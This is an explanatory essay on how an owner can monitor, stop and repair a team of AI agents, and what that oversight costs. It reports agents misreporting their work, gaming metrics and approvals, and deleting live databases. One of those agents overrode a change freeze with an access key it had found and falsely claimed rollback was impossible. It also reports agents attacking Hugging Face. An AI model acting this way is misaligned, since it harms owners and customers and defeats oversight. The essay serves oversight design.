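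Longer studies are rare. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and distinguished the parts of that work that interface design can improve from those it can't. But the tutors oversaw one assistant, not a group of agents with different jobs. Most research on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). There seems to be no published experiment in which owners of non-software businesses supervise 20 agents for weeks, or in which some of the agents send false numbers to the dashboard.

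### How a dashboard can mislead

An average can hide one failing agent. Suppose 19 agents handle 98 per cent of their cases correctly and one handles only 40 per cent. The average is 95.1 per cent, which looks fine. The dashboard should therefore plot each agent separately, so that the one at 40 per cent stands out.

Separate marks for each agent also show differences that are due to chance. If each of 20 agents handles 50 cases a day and 2 per cent go wrong at random, each agent will average one error a day, but at least one agent will have three or more on about four days in five. The shopkeeper therefore needs to see the number of cases and the previous days' results next to the error rate, and should read some of an agent's work before concluding that the agent is faulty.

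A more serious problem is that the numbers may come from the agents themselves, which can report work that never happened, as those at HurumoAI did. In Grunde-McLaughlin's first study, an agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log. Ordinary machines have caused similar mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but operators thought the light meant it was shut, and for over two hours they did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water.

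The dashboard should instead take each number from a record that the agents can't write to. Bank records show whether a payment left the account, carrier records show whether a parcel arrived, and customers can report whether anyone solved their problem. The dashboard should fetch these records with its own login, and the agents should have no access to its data or settings. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions. This would reveal a summary of work that no agent did, but it wouldn't have helped with the shopping cart, where the log itself was wrong.

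Independent records also have gaps. A bank record can show that $2,000 reached a supplier, but not whether the supplier delivered anything. Confirming delivery requires a second record, such as a delivery note signed by a person in the warehouse.

Missing information can look like good news. A complaint count of zero looks the same whether customers are happy or the complaint form has stopped working. The dashboard should therefore show when each number was last updated, and replace any number that is too old with "unknown". A separate program could also submit a test complaint every morning and raise an alert if it doesn't appear on the dashboard. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing whether an agent admits when it lacks information by giving it a task it can't complete, such as summarizing a file that someone has deliberately deleted.

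Finally, a number can improve while the business gets worse. If the shopkeeper judges her customer agents by how many cases they close, an agent can do well by closing cases it hasn't solved. In the experiment by Crandall and colleagues, people collected the most tokens with about six robots, but they lost more robots each time the team grew. A screen that counted only tokens would not have shown those losses. Zhao and colleagues report that an automatic manager raised the share of work one small AI model completed from 44 to 78 per cent, but they counted work as completed if the required files existed, whether or not their contents were right.

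A partial remedy is to show each target beside a number that gets worse if an agent cheats. The shopkeeper could show the number of closed cases next to the number of customers who wrote again about the same problem within a week. Some dissatisfied customers won't write again, so she also needs her random checks. Mitchell and colleagues worry that agents could game approvals too. If a developer trains an agent on how often users approve its plans, it may learn to write confident plans that tired people approve without checking carefully. They argue this from related research and have not tested it, but an owner can avoid the problem on her own dashboard by never treating her approval rate as a measure of the agents' quality.

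### One screen for an owner of 20 agents

Suppose the shopkeeper has 20 agents, of which ten answer customers, two give refunds, four set prices, two pay suppliers and two order stock. The shop refunds about $400 on a normal day and $600 on its busiest, and the payment company blocks refunds above $1,000 a day. Her screen could contain these elements:

| Element | Source | Normal range | Action |
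|---|---|---|---|
| Agents responding | A separate program that tests each agent every five minutes | 20 of 20 | Restart the silent agent |
| Refunds an hour, for each agent | Payment company's records | 0 to 3 | Pause that agent's refunds |
| Refund money left today | Payment company's records | $400 or more at closing time | Pause all refunds |
| Payments without an invoice and a signed delivery note | Bank's records, matched by ordinary software | 0 | Hold further payments and phone the supplier |
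| Products on sale below cost | The public website, compared with suppliers' price lists | 0 | Restore yesterday's prices |
| Complaints and repeat contacts today | A mailbox from which agents can't delete | 0 to 5 | Read them, then the agent's replies |
| Longest wait for an answer from the owner | The request queue's own clock | Under 1 hour | Answer it |
| Errors in the last 300 random checks | The owner's own notes | 0 to 3 | Check more work of the same kind |
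| Age of the oldest data | Time stamps from the bank and payment company | Under 15 minutes | Log in to the source directly |

Above the table, each of the 20 agents has a small grey mark in a fixed place. When a number goes out of range, the mark of the agent responsible changes colour and shape. If an agent stops responding, its mark becomes an empty outline, so that the agent doesn't appear to be working normally.

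At 11 a.m. one day, refund agent 2 has given eight $50 refunds in the past hour, bringing the day's total to $520. The daily cap is $1,000, so at $400 an hour the agent will reach it in 72 minutes. The top line of the screen reads "Refund agent 2: 8 refunds in the past hour, usually 0 to 3. Limit reached at about 12:10." A pause button and a link to the eight orders are beside it.

She can also use the projection to decide whether to read the orders before pausing the agent. At this rate, five minutes of reading costs at most about $33, so she can reasonably read them first. She may find that all eight customers received a broken lamp from the same delivery. In that case the agent is working correctly, and she needs to take the lamp off sale.

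When several things are wrong at once, the screen could list first the problem likely to cost the most in the next hour. Crandall and colleagues tested the idea of computing where a person should look next. They concluded that such advice should guide people rather than dictate to them, because small changes in circumstances can make the computation wrong. The shopkeeper may know that one small complaint comes from her best customer, so she should be free to open any item.

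Most of the ranges in the table are guesses, which she would replace with ranges based on her own records. If each range covered 95 per cent of ordinary hours, the eight numbers would produce about four out-of-range readings in a ten-hour day even when nothing was wrong. A reading slightly out of range should therefore only change colour, and she should be interrupted only when a reading is further out.

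She can test the design with Endsley's method. A colleague replays an hour from last month that contained a known fault, switches the screen off after ten seconds and asks her what was wrong, which agent was responsible and what she would have done. If she can't answer, the screen probably has too much on it, or the important number is in the wrong place.

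## Stepping in to stop, take over and repair

Pausing an agent takes one click, but an intervention involves more than the click. Suppose the shop's stock agent reads "box of 10" on a supplier's list as a single candle and orders ten times too many. The shopkeeper has six steps to get through:

| Step | What she does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees an order for 200 boxes of candles | She is asleep or busy |
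| Understand | Compares the order with the supplier's list | The agent gives her a plausible but false explanation |
| Decide | Chooses to pause ordering but keep the stock count running | She hesitates, or stops more than she needs to |
| Act | Pauses the agent's orders | A sub-agent goes on ordering |
| Confirm | Asks the supplier whether new orders are still arriving | She trusts a button that has turned grey |
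| Repair | Cancels the order and corrects the instructions | The repair causes a second fault |

She can take them in a different order. Knight Capital kept losing money while its staff looked for the cause, and she can avoid that by pausing the agent before she investigates. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the agent is at fault, and that a fault would cost $400 while she investigates. Leaving the agent running would then cost $40 on average, so she should pause it if the pause would cost the shop less than that.

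### How fast people and software act

In experiments, drivers of automated cars typically take control within a few seconds of the car's request. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done it once in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or a vibration. They took longer if they were using a handheld device.

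These averages probably make people look better at taking over than they are. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that participants knew they were in an experiment and that some may have taken much longer than the average. The slowest people matter most because they are the ones who crash. The combined analysis also covered only how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

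A person who has to take over from a distance needs more time. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite a study of remote driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. That figure covers the whole intervention, so it isn't directly comparable with the time a driver takes to grab the wheel. They add that better controls might shorten interventions, and that one study is not much to generalise from.

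Software can do serious damage before a person can stop it. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took 9 seconds. He alerted the company that hosted the data within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but too late to stop the deletion.

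Noticing can also take days. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that had ended a week earlier.

A supervisor who only reacts to faults can stop a run of wrong refunds partway through, but she will usually be too late to stop a single deletion. To prevent the deletion, she has to be paying attention before the agent acts.

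Nickerson and Skiena considered an example in which one person supervises several cars that drive themselves except in traffic circles, where the person has to steer. The person can fully control only one car at a time, so the cars must keep far enough apart that no two are in a circle at once. If other traffic can push them closer together, the person may have to send them through the city one by one. If the cars can pull over, each can wait outside the circle until the person is free. An owner could handle risky jobs the same way, such as moving the shop's customer records to a new system. Agents could prepare these jobs at any time, but start one only when she is at her desk and no other risky job is under way.

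### A deleted course platform

Alexey Grigorev lost the platform behind his online courses in February 2026. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post on his blog alexeyondata, he gives an unusually detailed timeline and blames himself.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers and databases according to a written description and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev put the new site in the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised him to keep them apart.

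Grigorev had left Terraform's state file, its record of the existing platform, on his old computer. When the agent started work at about 10 p.m., Terraform therefore began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed that the list of new items was suspiciously long and asked the agent why. The agent explained that Terraform was running as if nothing existed, and he cancelled the job. The live platform was still intact after this first intervention, but Terraform had already created some duplicates, which he left the agent to clear up.

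While the agent deleted duplicates, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the current one with it. The old file listed the live platform. The agent then proposed having Terraform remove everything it had created, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent go ahead. At about 11 p.m., Terraform removed the live database, the network and the servers.

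The loss happened during the repair, because nobody checked what the state file now listed before Terraform acted on it. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone had produced only some duplicates.

Grigorev discovered the deletion when he opened the course platform and it was down. He checked AWS's own console rather than rely on the agent to tell him what was missing. The console showed no usable backups either. Around midnight he asked AWS for help and paid for a faster support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Staff replied in about 40 minutes, found a backup that he couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He then checked that the homework was there and counted 1,943,200 rows in one table.

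Grigorev needed only an hour or so to understand the problem and get help, but the repair took a day and depended on people at another company.

An agent's own account can make it harder to understand what happened. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him he couldn't roll back to an earlier version. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin says it claimed to have destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation said the feature covered database changes. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable records on more than 1,200 executives.

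The agent at PocketOS wrote a fluent confession that listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats the confession as evidence of what went wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* objects that an AI system generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of its actions. The confession may be accurate, but an owner should check it against the logs before basing a repair on it.

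### When stopping causes harm

Cancelling Terraform partway left Grigorev with a half-built copy of his platform, and clearing that up led to the deletion. Any agent that stops partway through a job can leave a similar mess. Suppose the shopkeeper cuts off the payment agent while it works through 30 invoices. It has paid 12, has not started 17, and has sent one payment without hearing back from the bank. If she restarts the agent and it sends that payment again, the supplier may be paid twice. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference, so the bank or payment company can recognise and refuse the second attempt.

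Other systems may also depend on the one she stops. If she stops the stock agent but leaves the website running, the shop keeps selling candles it no longer has, and the customer agents promise delivery dates based on an outdated stock count. The harm can reach other businesses too. Crane writes that on the morning after PocketOS lost its database, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were.

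The shopkeeper therefore needs more than one way to stop an agent. She can let it finish its current job and take no new ones, which avoids half-finished work but lets a fault continue a little longer. She can let it keep collecting requests without acting on them, so that customers still get an acknowledgement. She can also revoke its access immediately, which may leave an invoice unfinished but is better than letting it keep sending money to a stranger.

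Whichever she chooses, the agent should end up in a safe state, where it can wait without causing further harm. The pricing agent might return to yesterday's prices, and the payment agent might hold its payments in a list, ready to send. Standing still isn't always safe, as when Waymo's cars stopped in the street during the power cut. She can find out what depends on each agent by stopping it for ten minutes on a quiet morning and seeing what else goes wrong.

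### Undo and backups

Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a database's storage through its website. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a deletion command sent directly by other software took effect immediately. The agent sent such a command, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

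Another customer had lost data the same way eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway extended the window to the direct route after the PocketOS case, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

An undo window helps only if it lasts longer than the owner takes to notice the mistake. With a 48-hour window, the shopkeeper is fairly safe if she looks at the shop every day. If she closes for a three-day weekend, a deletion on the first evening becomes permanent before she comes back.

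The age of a backup matters in the same way, because restoring it loses all data recorded since it was made. PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old copy, so three months of reservations disappeared. Crane spent a day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway give different accounts of the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same place as the data, so one command destroyed both. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and an owner in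 that position has to act as if there were no backup.

Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data because a provider held a copy that the agent couldn't reach. Neither had arranged this, so they were partly lucky. Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, a program also builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. It then switches the new database off but keeps it until the next night, so Grigorev has a recent replacement ready and pays only for storage.

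Some actions are hard or impossible to undo. The shopkeeper can't recall an email once a customer has read it, and a supplier may not return a payment. Delaying such actions gives her time to cancel any that are wrong. For example, the payment agent could hold every transfer for an hour, and few suppliers would mind the wait. After the delay, she can only apologise or ask for the money back.

Somebody also has to run the shop during the repair. The shopkeeper needs passwords that the agents can't change, a price list she can open without them, and a way to take card payments. She also needs to remember how to do the work.

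### Losing track and losing skill

A supervisor may take over badly because she doesn't know what is happening now, or because she can no longer do the job well. Experiments have shown the first problem much more clearly than the second.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people take over when automation fails in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made route decisions in a simulated car journey at five levels of automation, from working by hand to leaving everything to an expert system. The expert system then failed and they had to decide for themselves. People who had left everything to the system took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and the delay was smaller at intermediate levels. Full automation hardly affected how well people perceived the facts, but it reduced their understanding of what the facts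 meant. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason is that people process information less actively when they only watch.

The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to plan a route, so it shows a loss of awareness rather than skill. The shopkeeper could regain awareness by reading the past day's orders before she changes anything, if she has time.

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients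 in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

A fall of about a fifth within three months is worrying, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients before and after may have differed. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Even with AI, they found an adenoma in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period, below the rate before AI was introduced. Since this kind of AI usually helps doctors find more, something else probably changed too, such as the mix of patients or the time available for each.

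### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. The person using an agent usually has to supervise it too, and it acts faster than she can read, so she takes shortcuts, such as approving whatever sounds fluent. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. Over time she becomes worse at catching mistakes and relies on the agent more. Their argument extends Bainbridge's point that unused skills decline to attention and critical thinking.

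The direct evidence about agents mostly concerns the shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite a developer who finds approving an agent's steps "stultifying". But people who take shortcuts may still be able to work carefully when they need to. To show that supervision had damaged this ability, researchers would have to test people without agents before and after several months of supervising, and compare them with people who had done the work themselves, but Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study.

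The evidence cited for lasting harm comes mainly from other uses of AI. Early evidence suggests that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity, and some studies link AI use to weaker critical thinking. But writing an essay is not much like supervising a payment agent, and brain activity during a task does not measure skill. The endoscopists were not really supervisors either, because they carried out the examinations themselves. The claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising over months is plausible but mostly an extrapolation.

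Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while a long plan is already running. The second is that agents improve too quickly for people to adjust. The second seems weaker. A new model may make mistakes that the shopkeeper hasn't learned to expect, but her idea of a fair refund doesn't need to change with every model.

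She can try some of their remedies without waiting for better evidence. She could write down how she would handle a complaint before she reads the agent's suggestion, and keep answering customers herself one morning a month. People may not enjoy this, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Another remedy is to get each approval from someone who doesn't benefit from it, which a shopkeeper who works alone can't do.

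### Judging results instead of doing the work

If the shopkeeper's job is now to judge outcomes, she may not need the skills of the people who used to do the work, and losing some of those skills may do little harm. She doesn't need to understand the order software to see that a customer has waited two weeks for a lamp.

Grigorev's recovery partly supports this. He had to notice that his platform was down, decide that faster support was worth the money, and recognise his data when it came back. AWS staff did the part that required access to their hidden backup. An owner can often pay for such help if someone is available at midnight.

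But Grigorev couldn't judge the deletion's outcome until it had happened. To prevent it, he would have had to question a proposal that sounded logical, which required knowing what Terraform would remove and checking the state file. People also misjudge outcomes when bad work looks good. Knowing how to do the work helps in those cases, as it helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A shopkeeper's sense of a good outcome may also depend on practice, because she learned what annoys customers by talking to them.

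Forgetting how to do some tasks is therefore riskier for her than forgetting others. If an agent writes a clumsy product description, she will probably see it within a day or two and can pay someone to rewrite it. But a forged invoice from a new supplier can look perfect, and if it gets paid, she may not get the money back. She should keep checking new suppliers herself often enough to remember what a real one looks like.

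## What supervision costs and why owners may buy too little

The shopkeeper might take ten minutes to check a new supplier's invoice carefully, and she can't spend that time on anything else. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats review as a limited budget for this reason. A programmer who rechecks reliable code has less time for fragile code. Supervision is therefore a business cost, even though nobody bills the owner for it.

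An owner who counts only the time she spends watching her agents will underestimate what supervision costs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when people supervise an agent less closely, most of the checking moves to other jobs, such as setting limits, repairing mistakes and producing evidence if a customer disputes the result.

### How often to check

Suppose the shopkeeper checks an agent every *T* hours and each check costs her *c* dollars, mostly in time. Checking then costs *c*/*T* dollars an hour. Faults start at random, on average λ of them an hour, and each loses ℓ dollars an hour until the next check. A fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for *T*/2 hours. Together, the checks and the faults cost:

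Hourly cost = c/T + λℓT/2

If she checks less often, she saves on checks and loses more to faults. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/λℓ)

If a check costs $10, a fault occurs once in 200 hours and each fault loses $100 an hour until a check finds it, the best interval between checks is √(20/0.5), or about 6.3 hours.

| Interval between checks | Cost of checks per hour | Losses per hour | Total |
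|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10.00 | $0.25 | $10.25 |
| 3 hours | $3.33 | $0.75 | $4.08 |
| 6.3 hours | $1.58 | $1.58 | $3.16 |
| 12 hours | $0.83 | $3.00 | $3.83 |
| 24 hours | $0.42 | $6.00 | $6.42 |

She can only guess how often faults occur and what they cost, but she doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. Checking every 3 hours or every 12 costs less than a third more than checking at the best interval.

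The formula assumes that losses build up steadily, that faults rarely overlap, and that no alert or complaint reveals a fault before the next check. It does not help with a sudden loss like the deletion at PocketOS.

It also assumes that every check finds the fault and stops it at once, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If she has a 70 per cent chance of finding a fault at each check, some faults last into the next interval or the one after, and the best interval falls to 4.6 hours. That figure still assumes that each check gives her an independent chance of finding the fault. If she can't recognise a forged invoice at all, checking more often won't help.

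A similar calculation applies to approvals, where the owner chooses what share of actions to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model, which it does not estimate from data. If each unreviewed action does the same expected harm, she should review everything when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. Reviewing only some actions makes sense when errors spread because unreviewed actions build on one another. Suppose a review costs $1, and the expected harm per unreviewed action rises from 30 cents when she reviews nearly everything to 75 cents when she reviews nothing. In this model, she should review about 22 per cent of actions.

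### Why rare faults run longer

Suppose the agent becomes 100 times as reliable, with one fault in 20,000 hours. The best interval grows tenfold, to 63 hours, and the shopkeeper's total cost falls from $3.16 an hour to 32 cents. But each fault now runs for about 32 hours instead of 3 and costs her about $3,200 instead of $320.

A fault that runs for days in a reliable system is therefore not proof of neglect, much as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency. Still, the formula leaves out two reasons for her to check more often than every 63 hours. First, at that interval she would find a fault about once in 316 checks, compared with once in 32 before, and people tend to miss what they rarely find. Second, the formula counts one loss of $3,200 the same as ten losses of $320, although the single large loss might be harder for a small shop to survive.

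### When other people bear the loss

So far the shopkeeper has paid for every fault herself. Suppose instead that nine tenths of the loss falls on other people, such as customers whose addresses the agent has been sending to a stranger. She now loses only $10 an hour from a fault, so her best interval rises to 20 hours.

| | Check every 6.3 hours | Check every 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost per hour (checks and her share of losses) | $1.74 | $1.00 |
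| Other people's losses per hour | $1.42 | $4.50 |
| Total | $3.16 | $5.50 |

By checking less often, she saves 74 cents an hour and costs everyone else $3.08. She may not intend any harm, since she sees only her own costs. If the agent is also 100 times as reliable, her best interval becomes 200 hours, or more than eight days.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach the same conclusion for an economy of firms that run agents. Each firm bears only a fraction of the harm its agents do, and the smaller that fraction, the less it spends on verification (checking what agents have done). They add that a firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that help other firms, but nobody pays the firm for that benefit.

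*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) argues that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. In its model, an owner jointly chooses how much AI to run and how much to verify, whereas the interval formula takes the number of agents as given. Unless firms face a common risk, society would be better off if they all cut verification slightly at the same time. With a common risk, shifting some spending from AI to verification helps, even when adding verification without reducing AI would not. An owner's mistake may therefore be to run too many agents for the checking she does. If she has twenty agents but can supervise only ten properly, she might do better to turn off ten than to check all twenty half as often.

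### What would make an owner check more

The most direct way to get the shopkeeper to check more often is to make her pay for the harm to others. If she paid for all of it, she would go back to checking every 6.3 hours. If she paid for only half, her best interval would still fall from 20 hours to 8.5.

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their software does. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. They consider it unsettled whether anyone who deploys an agent should be strictly liable, which means paying for harm even after taking proper care. They worry that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all if owners had no practical way to manage or insure against the risk. They also mention California's suit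 against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, which will test what counts as adequate safeguards for an AI developer.

Liability does little to prevent harm that nobody notices or that nobody can trace to the shop. It also does less to deter an owner who couldn't pay. If the shop is worth $20,000, a possible claim of $1 million worries her no more than one of $50,000.

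Insurance solves part of that problem because it compensates victims. But an insured owner bears less of each loss, so she has less reason to check unless the insurer charges her more for checking less. An insurer could ask for her review records, or plant a few faults and see how many she catches. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell guaranteed results instead of agents, and to pay when an agent fails. The seller would then have the stronger reason to check, and could spread the cost of finding a fault over many customers.

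In the standard theory of audits, larger fines reduce the number of audits and leave the number of violations unchanged. Suppose the shopkeeper saves $100 a month by skipping checks and faces a $1,000 fine if an inspector catches her. She will stop skipping once the chance of an audit is above 10 per cent. If the fine doubles, a 5 per cent chance is enough, so an inspector who finds audits expensive can carry out half as many. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews this "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments that only partly support it. Higher fines led to fewer inspections, but people also broke the rules less than the theory predicts. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance.

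Reputation works best when customers can see the fault. A customer whose lamp never arrives will complain, but one who pays 40 cents too much probably won't notice. Catalini and colleagues fear that buyers won't be able to tell checked work from unchecked work, and that cheaper unchecked work will then drive out the rest. This seems a greater danger with legal advice or accounts than with lamps.

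### Evidence from software teams

The best evidence on what happens when output grows faster than people can check it comes from software companies, where a colleague traditionally reviews each code change before it goes in. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should, within a year, double the number of changes each engineer completed. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

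The company reached its target after ten months. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, and review changed accordingly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

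Because the total number of changes had tripled, people still reviewed more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without comment. So human review didn't hold output back much at this company, mostly because the company let changes through without it.

It is unclear whether that did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. If the old reviews had been catching many serious errors, He and colleagues would probably have seen signs of it. They warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company was unusually well suited to it, with no limit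 on spending for the tools.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra work done with AI tools reaches users. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more pieces of work and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases. Four app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

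Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to stages that still need people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. For example, in a stage with that elasticity where the two start at the same level and carry equal weight, doubling the AI's output without more human effort would raise production by 21 per cent. Unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26 per cent.

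The human stages include combining and releasing software as well as reviewing it, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop is due to review. Some developers may also have started projects they never meant to release. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes more direct evidence about review from the vendor Faros AI, which collected data from over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 per cent more changes, and review took 91 per cent longer.

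In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the volume and poor quality of AI-assisted changes tire reviewers and lead to shallow reviews. Developers disagree about how to respond. Some conclude that human review is the obstacle, and one company, StrongDM, forbids it in the instructions it gives its agents. Others want a person to remain accountable at every step.

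### Is checking becoming the scarce resource?

In September 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public pieces of work on GitHub that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. The paper cautions that this count doesn't show how much usable software the work added. Catalini and colleagues argue that the same growth will happen wherever software can measure success. As the cost of doing work falls towards the cost of computing, the amount people can afford to verify becomes the limit on useful output.

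In their model, the cost of verifying a task depends on an expert's wage, how long the result takes to show, and how much experience the expert has. A programmer sees within seconds that code doesn't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that an investment was bad. More experienced experts check faster but charge more. If an expert with twice the experience needs half the time and charges three times as much per hour, her check costs 50 per cent more.

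Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink. Beginners become experts by doing routine work, which agents now take over, and experts who correct an agent produce the data that trains it to replace them. Tasks then run unchecked when verifying them costs more than the owner will pay. This is a theory, and they leave the full formal treatment of its later parts to a future version. They don't have the data to show whether these things will happen, or how fast.

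Catalini and colleagues accept that software can do the checking for some work, such as mathematical proofs, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For other work, they warn that an AI checker with the same blind spots as the agent gives the owner false confidence.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A good automatic checker has to be accurate, inexpensive to run and hard to fool, even for a system trained to get past it. The paper finds such checkers only in areas with formal rules, such as proofs, running programs and games. It also simulates a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. When picking the best of 4,096 candidates, this checker achieved only half the gain of a perfect one, so generating more candidates doesn't make up for poor checking.

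Better agents may need less checking. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed 1.1 per cent of changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.6 per cent of those made by humans. The lower rate is encouraging, but people may give agents easier jobs, and the figures exclude mistakes that nobody noticed.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) gives a further reason why better AI may not be enough. It describes how anyone can use a cheap, unreliable system to produce plausible scientific papers that others then have to check. A shopkeeper faces the same problem from outside, because however good her own agents become, strangers can use theirs to send her forged invoices and invented complaints.

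Catalini and colleagues' argument seems right for work that no program can test and whose failures show up late. Such work is perhaps a small part of running a shop. Ordinary software can match payments to orders and deliveries at almost no cost, leaving the owner time for new suppliers and angry customers.

### Jobs and pay

If human checking becomes scarce, people who do it well should earn more. There seem to be no good figures yet on what supervisors of AI agents earn or how many of them companies hire. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 84 per cent of companies had not redesigned jobs to fit AI. Deloitte expects more roles that involve judgement, investigation and stepping in, but gives no numbers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 50 per cent more people took part in reviewing, which suggests more demand for the work but not necessarily better pay.

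Catalini and colleagues predict that pay will diverge. Experts who can take responsibility for a result should do well in fields where failure is expensive, such as health care and finance, and may concentrate in a few large firms that can afford to guarantee their work. People who do narrower checks may lose out, because each correction they make helps to automate the next one. Waymo's remote assistants, half of whom work overseas, may be an early sign that companies will look for cheaper supervisors where the questions are simple.

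Higher pay for supervisors would also reduce supervision. If the shopkeeper hires someone to check her agents and the cost of a check doubles from $10 to $20, the best interval between checks rises from 6.3 hours to 8.9.

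## Whether supervisors have meaningful control

Meaningful control requires that a person can understand, foresee and change what a system does, and can fairly be held responsible for it. An owner can check her agents at the recommended frequency and still have little control over them. For example, she may learn of a bad payment after the money has gone, or press a stop button that leaves half the system running.

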